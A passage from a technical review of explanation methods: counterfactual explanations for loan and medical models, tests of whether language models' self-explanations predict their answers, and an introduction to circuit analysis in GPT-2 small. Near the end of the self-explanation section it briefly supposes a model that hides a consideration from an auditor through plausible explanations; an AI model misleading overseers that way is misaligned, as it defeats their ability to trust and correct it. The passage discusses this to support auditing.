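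Searching only for a nearby input can also produce an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change that makes a model give a very different output. In an image, the change may be invisible to people. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what their changes mean to people. People can understand "a higher income" as a reason, but not a slight change to thousands of pixels.

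### Several scores instead of one

A method that adds distance, number of changes and realism into one score has to decide in advance how much each is worth. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, keep the scores separate. Their method, MOC, tries to minimise four of them:

- $o_1$ is the gap between the model's output and the desired range, or zero if the output is within it.
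- $o_2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \delta(x_j, x^*_j)$ is the distance from the person's input $x^*$, where $p$ is the number of features. For a numerical feature, $\delta$ is the difference divided by the feature's range. For a category, it is 1 if the value changed and 0 otherwise.
- $o_3$ is the number of features that changed.
- $o_4$ is the distance to the nearest real example in the training data, measured in the same way as $o_2$.

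*counterfactuals* (2023), an R package that includes MOC, calls these properties validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. In the terms used so far, sparsity measures simplicity and plausibility measures realism.

The table gives the last three scores for three ways to turn our applicant's approval into a refusal.

| Change | Distance from her | Features changed | Distance to nearest real person |
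|---|---|---|---|
| She has a past default | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| She has no job | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| She has no job and a low income | 2/3 | 2 | 0 |

The first change is at least as good as the others on every score, so it is the only one on the Pareto front. Simplicity and realism conflict only if she wants to know what would lead to a refusal while her record stays clean. The front then contains the other two changes, and she has to choose between a shorter explanation and one that describes a person who could exist.

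The plausibility score also becomes less sensitive as features are added. If the lender recorded 30 features, an unemployed high earner who matched a real person on every other feature would be at a distance of only 1/30 from the data. Estimating the data's density instead would avoid this in principle but is hard with many features.

MOC uses a genetic algorithm that starts with a set of altered inputs, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on all the scores. It also favours candidates with unusual feature values, to give the user a varied set. One version makes the candidates more realistic by drawing each new value from those that are likely given the person's other features.

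Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a German credit dataset with nine features. The model gave a 22-year-old woman a 41% probability of being a good credit risk, and they searched for changes that would raise it to at least 50%. MOC returned 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the target. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% reduced the amount. A user is unlikely to read all 82, but this pattern shows her which features to consider first. However, the model's accuracy was only 64%, so the advice is a better guide to satisfying the model than to becoming a better credit risk.

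### What the scores miss

An example from the same work shows simplicity giving way to realism. A model estimated that a patient had an 89% probability of diabetes, and MOC looked for changes that would bring this below 50%. Four of the results, with values rounded, were:

| New values | Features changed | Distance from patient | Distance to nearest real patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 28 (was 120) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
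| Glucose 95, body mass index 15 (was 42) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Glucose 80, insulin 41 (was 150), body mass index 29, family history score 0.17 (was 0.78) | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Glucose 80, insulin 17, body mass index 29, family history score 0.31, age 44 (was 48) | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Each extra change brings the counterfactual closer to a real patient. But the distances understate how bad the first two suggestions are. A glucose level of 28 mg/dL would be a medical emergency, and a body mass index of 15 is severely underweight. The distances are only 0.10 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they average over eight features, most of which didn't change.

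The last suggestion has the best plausibility score, but the patient would have to be four years younger and have different relatives. Plausibility measures whether such a person could exist, not whether this patient could become that person. The loan model has the same problem because one of its inputs is whether the applicant has ever defaulted. Many people have clean records, so "no past default" is plausible, but an applicant can't undo a real default. She can use the advice only if the record is wrong or the lender disregards old defaults.

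Researchers call this further requirement actionability. MOC lets users fix features such as age and restrict the range of others, but someone has to know which features to restrict.

Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with three other methods on ten datasets. For every counterfactual from DiCE, MOC found an alternative that was no worse on any of the four scores and better on at least one. It did the same for 31% to 100% of the counterfactuals from Recourse. The share was not always 100% because Recourse's counterfactuals often stayed closer to the original input. The comparisons favour MOC because it was designed to optimise the scores they use, but Dandl and colleagues also limited every method to ten counterfactuals, which put MOC at a disadvantage.

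They also compared two versions of MOC. The version with more realistic mutations and a better starting set produced counterfactuals that were closer to both the original input and the data but changed more features. This is direct evidence that counterfactuals can become less simple as they become more realistic, on ordinary datasets as well as in invented examples.

How a user should choose from the front remained an open question. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) addresses this question for counterfactuals collected from several methods. For image classifiers, *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) gives users a three-dimensional plot of the front, with example images from different parts of it.

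Realism may also help users less than designers expect. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people in an abstract setting learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Participants in such a setting have little outside knowledge to make an implausible example seem odd, so the result may not extend to loans or medicine. Still, it suggests that designers should test whether realism helps their users.

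A realistic counterfactual can also still hold if the lender replaces its model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses a similar search to find counterfactuals that hold across several models. If two models agree on all real inputs, a counterfactual between real inputs holds for both. For example, a model that accepts a high income in place of a job agrees with ours on every real applicant. If the approved applicant lost only her job, our model would refuse her but the other would still approve her. Both would refuse her if she lost the job and the high income.

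### Counterfactuals connected to no real case

A model can also give the desired output in a small region of inputs by an accident of training. Suppose a neural network refuses nearly everyone with a low income but approves those with incomes between £20,100 and £20,200. An applicant with £20,000 would get a counterfactual that is close, simple and faithful to the model, but no successful applicant ever had such an income.

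Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it, without crossing the decision boundary, to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. In the income example, the counterfactual at £20,150 is not justified, because any path from it to a genuine approval would cross a region of refusals.

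Their test, Local Risk Assessment, looks for unjustified regions near a given input:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly places in another class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points uniformly inside the ball and keep those that the model places in the same class as that training example.
3. Link any two of these points that are less than a small distance $\epsilon$ apart. Points that a chain of links connects to the training example are justified.
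4. For the groups of points left over, extend the search outwards to the next nearest suitable training example, and repeat. A group that stops growing before it reaches one is unjustified.

If the ball contains $n_J$ justified points and $n_U$ unjustified ones, the test gives two scores for the input $x$:

$$S_x = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n_U > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_x = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_J}$$

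$S_x$ records whether there is any risk of an unjustified counterfactual, and $R_x$ estimates how large that risk is. Laugel and colleagues average both over ten runs and many inputs.

Laugel and colleagues demonstrated their test on the half-moons data with a deliberately simple random forest of only three trees. The forest classified 98% of the held-out points correctly, but the test still found a square region where it predicted a class that had no training examples in that region. Across several datasets, they describe the risk of unjustified counterfactuals as "quite high". In a second test, they found that most of the leading counterfactual methods didn't distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones.

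$R_x$ may understate the danger, because it weights every part of the ball equally, whereas a counterfactual method searches for the nearest change of output. Every search could end in a pocket that fills only 1% of the ball if that pocket lies right beside the input. The test can also miss small pockets if it samples too few points, and its running time grows with the square of the number sampled.

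A counterfactual can be justified and still be unrealistic. A linear model with two classes puts each class on one side of a flat boundary, so a straight path between any two points in the same class stays within that class. Every counterfactual for such a model is therefore justified, provided the model correctly classifies at least one training example in the new class. If our law student's model were linear, the grade average of 8.4 would be justified too. In his thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) accordingly treats counterfactuals outside the data distribution and unjustified counterfactuals as separate risks.

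Both risks can occur even in faithful explanations, because the model does give the output stated in the counterfactual. A developer may want to see an unjustified counterfactual because it reveals a fault in the model. But Laugel and colleagues point out that an explanation not based on any medical case would be useless or dangerous to a doctor choosing a treatment.

### One change for many people

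Group counterfactuals give one instruction to many people. A lender could instead send each refused applicant a separate counterfactual, but these wouldn't show how the model treats applicants in general. The loan model refuses four of the six real combinations: two with a job and a past default (one at each income level), and two with no job (one with a past default and one without). The table shows how many of these four would be approved under each instruction, assuming that applicants can clear a default from their record.

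| Instruction | Features mentioned | Applicants approved | Average changes by those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a job | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Clear the default | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Get a job or clear the default | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Get a job and clear the default | 2 | 4 of 4 | 1.25 |

The most general instruction is longer than the first two, but it doesn't require most applicants to change anything more, because they already meet half of it. Only the person with no job and a default has to make both changes. The "or" version could mislead her, since she could follow either half of it and still be refused.

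Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, automate this kind of summary with a method called AReS. It produces a small number of short rule sets, each giving the changes for a defined group of people. Its objective favors changes that produce the desired output, rules that are easy to interpret, and low total effort across the population. In experiments and user studies, they report that the summaries can help decision makers detect bias. For instance, an auditor could see from a summary that a model requires larger changes from one group than from another, which would be hard to notice in thousands of individual letters.

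*GLOBE-CE* (2023) gives everyone in a group the same direction of change but lets the size vary. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose two scores add up to at least 10, and three refused applicants have totals of 9, 7 and 3. "Raise your first score" works for all of them, but they need 1, 3 and 7 extra points. If the lender considers an increase of more than 5 points unrealistic, the instruction works for two people, with an average increase of 2 points. Without the limit, it works for all three, with an average increase of about 3.7.

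A small average change can mean that a method has left out the people who need the largest changes. *GLOBE-CE* compares its method with AReS on four datasets and three types of model, measuring the share of people served, the average size of the changes (called "cost") and the computing time. It divides numerical features into ten bins and limits the cost to ten bins, equivalent to moving one feature across its entire range. GLOBE-CE was the most reliable overall. A faster version of AReS had a lower cost in one case, a neural network trained on data about reoffending, but it served far fewer people.

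A shared direction is simple to state, but how far to move along it still has to be calculated for each person. A direction that is realistic for some people may also produce impossible inputs for others, as "lose your job" does for high earners in the loan population.

### Rules that change one feature

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) builds general rules from the smallest possible changes. Its method, RaMiCo, pairs inputs from different classes, copies one feature value at a time from one input to the other, and records each swap that changes the model's output. It then averages the swaps that involve the same feature and the same change of class, giving rules such as "if age increases from about 30 to about 35, the class changes from 0 to 1".

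In the loan model, single swaps give two rules for turning a refusal into an approval: "get a job" and "clear the default". Neither alone is enough for the applicant with no job and a default. To explain an individual case, RaMiCo finds the recorded swaps that started from the most similar people and applies them together. With two records, this applicant could get both rules, which together would lead to approval. Using more records makes explanations less simple, but Gagliardi and colleagues found that it increased fidelity.

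Gagliardi and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of inputs for which the suggested changes had the predicted effect. Across five datasets and two types of model, it averaged 73.7% for RaMiCo, 61.3% for LORE and 70.2% for MRT, a method that takes rules from a surrogate decision tree. RaMiCo also had the shortest rules. But MRT had higher fidelity than RaMiCo in four of the ten comparisons, including both on a dataset about cars, where it reached 92% and RaMiCo 81%. They acknowledge that single-feature rules can miss interactions between features. On data about telephone customers, all three methods scored below 50%, meaning that their suggested changes failed more often than they worked.

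More rules also described more of the model. When Gagliardi and colleagues explained a decision tree trained on census data, increasing the number of starting examples from 10 to 100 raised the average number of rules from 31 to 51 and the share of the tree's leaves that the rules matched from 21% to 39%. They call this share coverage, but it doesn't measure how many people the rules apply to, because every leaf counts equally regardless of how many people it holds.

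RaMiCo checks realism with an isolation forest, which scores how easily random splits separate an input from the rest of the data. On a scale where 0 is the most ordinary training example and 1 the most unusual, most of RaMiCo's average scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. Gagliardi and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 as typical of the data, but the typical score will be lower if most examples are ordinary and a few are very unusual. Each rule's score is also an average over its swaps, so a rule that losing a job leads to refusal could get an acceptable score even if some of its swaps produced unemployed people with high incomes.

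### Whether elaborate generators make text more realistic

Realism is harder to define for text, where a counterfactual is an edited version of a document. If a classifier labels "This is a good article" as positive, changing "good" to "bad" might change the label to negative. Deleting or replacing words at random can produce sentences that nobody would write, so many recent methods use a neural network to generate the edited text.

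Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Expliquer une boîte noire sans boîte noire*, ask whether this is worthwhile. They divide the methods into transparent ones, which add, remove or replace words, and opaque ones, which convert the document $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, add some noise $\epsilon$ and convert the result back into text:

$$z' = g^{-1}(g(x) + \epsilon)$$

The opaque approach represents the document as numbers in a latent space, where nearby points are supposed to have similar meanings. This should keep the text fluent, but a person can't interpret the numbers, so the method uses a second black box to explain the first.

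Delaunay and colleagues built two simpler methods for comparison. Growing Net looks up each word in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and collects closely related words with the same part of speech, including synonyms and antonyms. It makes 2,000 copies of the document and replaces one word in each. If no copy changes the classifier's output, it replaces two words in each, and so on. It returns the copy that changes the output and is closest in meaning to the original. Growing Language works the same way but uses a language model to find similar words.

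Delaunay and colleagues tested both kinds of method on three standard language tasks. They found that opaque methods could add complexity without a significant improvement in applications such as detecting fake news and judging whether a review is positive. Their own two methods outperformed the opaque ones, largely because the opaque methods often produced text that looked nothing like the original. A small movement in the latent space could change most of the words.

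A fluent sentence on another subject may be realistic as text, but it doesn't show the reader which words in her document mattered. It sacrifices simplicity, and most of the explanation, for a kind of realism that replacing a single word with a suitable alternative can often provide. The comparison is limited because Delaunay and colleagues designed the winning methods themselves, and because Growing Language uses a latent space to choose replacement words, so its edits are transparent but the way it determines which words are similar is not.

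## Language models explaining their own answers

The explanations described so far come from separate methods that study a model from outside. Users can also ask a large language model to explain its own answer. The explanation is easy to read, but it is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed testing such explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader who has seen a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions. In their main example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. This explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 said the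 opposite.

### Steps of the test

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions that it should help with. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this, and generated six or ten questions per explanation, depending on the task.
3. A person decides whether the explanation settles how the model will answer each new question. If it does, the person records a prediction. If not, the question is left out.
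4. The model answers the settled questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the predictions.

The third step is the hardest to make objective. Suppose a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation was enough to predict how the model would answer when asked whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because it doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

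Chen and colleagues count a question as settled only if the explanation logically implies an answer. Readers must follow the explanation even where it is wrong, but can use common knowledge to fill gaps. If a model claims that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should predict that it will say pigs can too. A model that doesn't know pigs are omnivores could say they can't without contradicting itself, but the test would still count this against the explanation.

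### Precision and generality

Let $C^*$ be the set of settled questions, $h(x')$ the reader's prediction for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. Precision is the share of settled questions that the reader predicts correctly, much like the precision of an if-then rule on the inputs it covers. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of settled questions. Chen and colleagues calculate similarity in three ways, the simplest of which divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "can".

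Suppose a model says that eagles can fly, and we test two possible explanations for its answer on six questions. Four ask whether penguins, ostriches, emus and kiwis can fly, and two ask about bald eagles and golden eagles. The model answers all six correctly, saying yes only for the eagles.

| Explanation | Questions settled | Predicted correctly | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Birds can fly" | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.70 |
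| "Eagles can fly" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.50 |

The vague explanation implies an answer to every question, but the answer is usually wrong. The narrow one implies answers to only two questions, both correct. The two eagle questions contain four different words between them and share two, "eagles" and "fly", so their similarity is 1/2. The penguin and ostrich questions share one word of three, so their similarity is 1/3.

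Chen and colleagues measure generality by the variety of the generated questions, because nobody has a list of everything people might ask a language model. Coverage, by contrast, is a share of a known population. We could say that "no default" covers half of the loan population because we had a list of the six combinations.

Variety and coverage can move in opposite directions. If we added ten questions about other kinds of eagle, "birds can fly" would settle at least as large a share of the list, but its generality would fall because the new questions are so alike. An explanation that settled only the penguin and ostrich questions would have a generality of 0.67, almost as high as that of an explanation that settled all six.

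Precision also depends on which questions the generator writes. If we replace the four flightless birds with sparrows, robins, crows and gulls, the precision of "birds can fly" rises from 33% to 100%, while its generality stays at 0.70. Most birds can fly, so the new list is closer to a random selection of birds, but the old one is more useful for finding the explanation's mistakes.

### Precise explanations and convincing ones

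Chen and colleagues compared chain-of-thought explanations, where the model writes its reasoning before its answer, with post-hoc explanations, which it writes after answering. They tested both on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, and Stanford Human Preference (SHP), where the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The table shows precision.

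| Model and explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

"Do Models Explain Themselves?" describes precision of about 80% as low for questions with only two possible answers. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, but writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference. The models' explanations were less precise on StrategyQA than on SHP, even though StrategyQA was the easier task for them (75.9% of answers correct, against 66.7% on SHP).

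To check the test, Chen and colleagues made each model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

The SHP results are less certain because GPT-4 made the predictions in place of people. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other (0.30 and 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). These scores mainly show how little people agreed on this task. On StrategyQA, people made the predictions, and their agreement with each other was 0.50.

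Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the formula, although different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of nearly 0.4. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more precise. Precision and generality were also almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05, so the conflict in the bird example was not a general pattern in the data.

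### Who checks the questions

Annotators in this test judge only whether the explanation settles each generated question, and on StrategyQA about 59% of the questions passed. No one checks whether a real user would ask them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generators probably miss many relevant questions, and say that users and developers should decide which ones matter to them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises generated questions for being irrelevant, unrealistic or too far from the original. In one example, taken from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation gives the weight of a hummingbird as 2 grams and a pea as 1 gram, and the new question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.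 Mayne and colleagues also found that an existing method for generating altered cases produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients.

They instead take the new cases from real datasets. A model might predict whether one patient has heart disease and explain why. The reader then predicts the model's answer for another patient in the data who differs in at most two features. This makes the cases realistic without anyone having to check them, but it needs a suitable dataset, which doesn't exist for most questions people ask a chatbot.

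The choice of questions also affects how useful explanations appear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared questions that language models wrote freely with questions made by specific edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. When people predicted GPT-4's answers, seeing its explanation raised their accuracy by six percentage points on questions with added facts, but lowered it by two on questions GPT-3.5 wrote. Each type had only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

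### Whether the explanation adds anything

A high precision score doesn't show that the explanation helped the reader predict the model's answers. Language models usually get easy questions right, so a reader who knows the facts can often predict their answers without an explanation. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without one. ALMANACS (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, uses a language model as the predictor and scores explanation methods by how much they improve its predictions on new inputs.

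In Hong and Roth's study, explanations barely helped people predict GPT-4's answers. The 28 participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

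Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did. Average accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without them. On the questions that people also answered, the language model and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

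Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. The main score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

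If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models gave better explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predictions about diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending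 on the model.

Part of the remaining error is unrelated to the explanations, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of only 78% for one of the Qwen models. That model scored 36%, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

A language model can also be a misleading judge of explanations if its prior knowledge of the task lets it predict a classifier's outputs without them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. Always predicting the correct label would score 50%. Models given only the task and the class names scored over 70% on several datasets, so they predicted at least 40% of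 the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

Hiding the class names created another problem. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only named the class the classifier had chosen, and it beat every real method because it revealed what labels such as "Class 1" meant. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in any such test, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong. Their experiments tested explanations of separate classifiers, so they don't show that the gains found by Mayne and colleagues are false. But they suggest that a small gain may occur because the predictor doesn't use the explanations, as well as because the explanations contain little information.

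### Summaries and medical advice

Yes/no answers are easy to compare with a prediction, but no one could predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small pieces of information. Suppose a model explains that its summary of a news article should include the main event, a quotation and a date. This explanation predicts what the model's summary of another article will include only if that article contains all three. If the new summary includes the event and the date but no quotation, two of the three predicted pieces appear, so precision is 2/3.

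They applied this to news summaries and to answers to medical questions. In the evaluation with human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

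Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain their answers better on tasks that depend on skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as giving medical advice. A small change in a patient's description can rightly change the advice, so an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next.

However, the difference in generality came partly from the prompts. The news prompt instructed the model to describe only abstract themes and threatened a heavy penalty for being too specific, while the medical prompt asked for the important details of the patient's case. The high precision for news is also less impressive than it looks, because most summaries mention the main event whether or not the explanation includes it. The score isn't compared with one for predictions made without the explanation, so it gives credit for statements that are true of almost any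 summary.

The medical scores also have problems. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of the 90 medical questions it generated met the condition for being settled. Generating ten questions per explanation instead of three raised generality from 0.50 to 0.60 for news and from 0.19 to 0.23 for medicine. Limpijankit and colleagues don't consider this increase noticeable, but it is larger than some of the differences between models in their results, so comparisons should use the same number of questions.

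### Length

Precision, generality and NSG have no penalty for length. A model could "explain" one answer by listing its answers to a hundred unrelated questions, and the list would score well on both precision and generality. The table of all eight loan combinations had the same problem, since it was perfectly faithful but not brief.

One remedy is to give every method the same amount of space. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for explanations made up of important parts of the input. It shows the predictor the same number of distinct words or word fragments from each type of explanation. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how long an explanation should be. In Hong and Roth's study, step-by-step reasoning helped language models slightly less than post-hoc explanations did, so writing out more of the reasoning doesn't necessarily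 make a model easier to predict.

Shorter explanations can also be less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the input so that their own answer would change. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people gave, but these edits were less likely to change the model's answer. Scoring the explanations by size and plausibility would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

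### Predicting an answer without knowing its cause

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers without describing what caused them. If a language model used our loan rule, "high income and no default" would be such an explanation. It gives the right answer for every real applicant it covers, but it cites income, which the model ignores. Hong and Roth make the same point about their own results, and don't claim that explanations that improve predictions faithfully describe the model's internal process.

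One reply is that better questions can separate a cause from something merely correlated with it. In the loan example, that means asking about an unemployed high earner. A test that uses only real cases, like that of Mayne and colleagues, could never ask this, so its realism makes it worse at finding causes.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test what causes a model's behaviour by editing its prompts. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, then changes parts of the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters, "max" and "min", whose names didn't match what they did. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses.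 This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, but Karvonen and colleagues say they are explaining the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

Another reply is that a model may know something about itself that outsiders don't. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements achieved 88% to 95% of the original NSG, so most of the benefit came from information another model could supply without access to the first model's reasoning.

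Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour or each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because that study compared written explanations from larger models, while this one compared yes/no predictions after training. Together, the studies suggest that any advantage from self-knowledge is small.

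Training models to write better explanations has had mixed results. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on CHIVE's explanations, the resulting explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method from Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint but only 2 on more general questions. Success on a narrow test is therefore weak evidence that a model can explain its ordinary behaviour.

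How much this objection matters depends on the reader's purpose. A loan applicant may only need a reliable prediction of how the model would treat her after a realistic change. An auditor who reads a model's explanations to catch deception also needs to know what caused its answers, because an explanation could let her predict nearly all of them and still omit the one consideration the model was hiding. Mayne and colleagues note that NSG measures average performance and say they don't know whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead. Finding the cause in that case may require evidence from the network's internal activations.

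## Explaining the inside of a network: circuits and sparse features

A neural network turns an input into an output by calculating many intermediate numbers, called activations. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses them to find out what causes a network's outputs. A network that had learned the loan rule might contain one unit that is on when the applicant has a job, another that is on when she has no past default, and a third that is on only when the first two are. An auditor who could read those units would know that income plays no part, without testing the network on unemployed high earners.

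Real networks are harder to interpret. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. A circuit is a subset of these components that is thought to perform a particular task, so counting its components is one way to score its simplicity.

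### A circuit of 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to supply a missing name at the end of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John then gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

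Their circuit has 26 heads and works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names, but left the MLPs in place. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the task requires more than these 26 heads.

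They scored performance by how much higher the model rates the right name than the wrong one, before it converts these ratings into probabilities. If $F(M)$ is the average difference for the whole model and $F(C)$ the average for the circuit, their three tests are:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components, where $\setminus K$ means that those components have been knocked out.
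- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that knocking out $v$ as well as $K$ makes a large difference.

Faithfulness is not enough, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the loan network contains two identical copies of the "job and no default" calculation and approves anyone whom either copy approves. A circuit with one copy matches every decision, so it is faithful. But if we knock out that copy in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit rejects everyone while the network's decisions stay the same. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and adding the second copy to complete it doubles its size.

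Wang and colleagues found backup components of this kind in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The circuit did fairly well on the faithfulness test. Its average difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which is 87% of the model's performance. Because this score compares averages, a circuit whose difference was too large on some sentences and too small on others could still score perfectly. The fidelity measures in earlier sections compare outputs one input at a time.

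The completeness result depended on how $K$ was chosen. The gap was small when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole group of heads, but it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score, when $K$ was built up one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. For minimality, every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1% of the original score for some choice of $K$.

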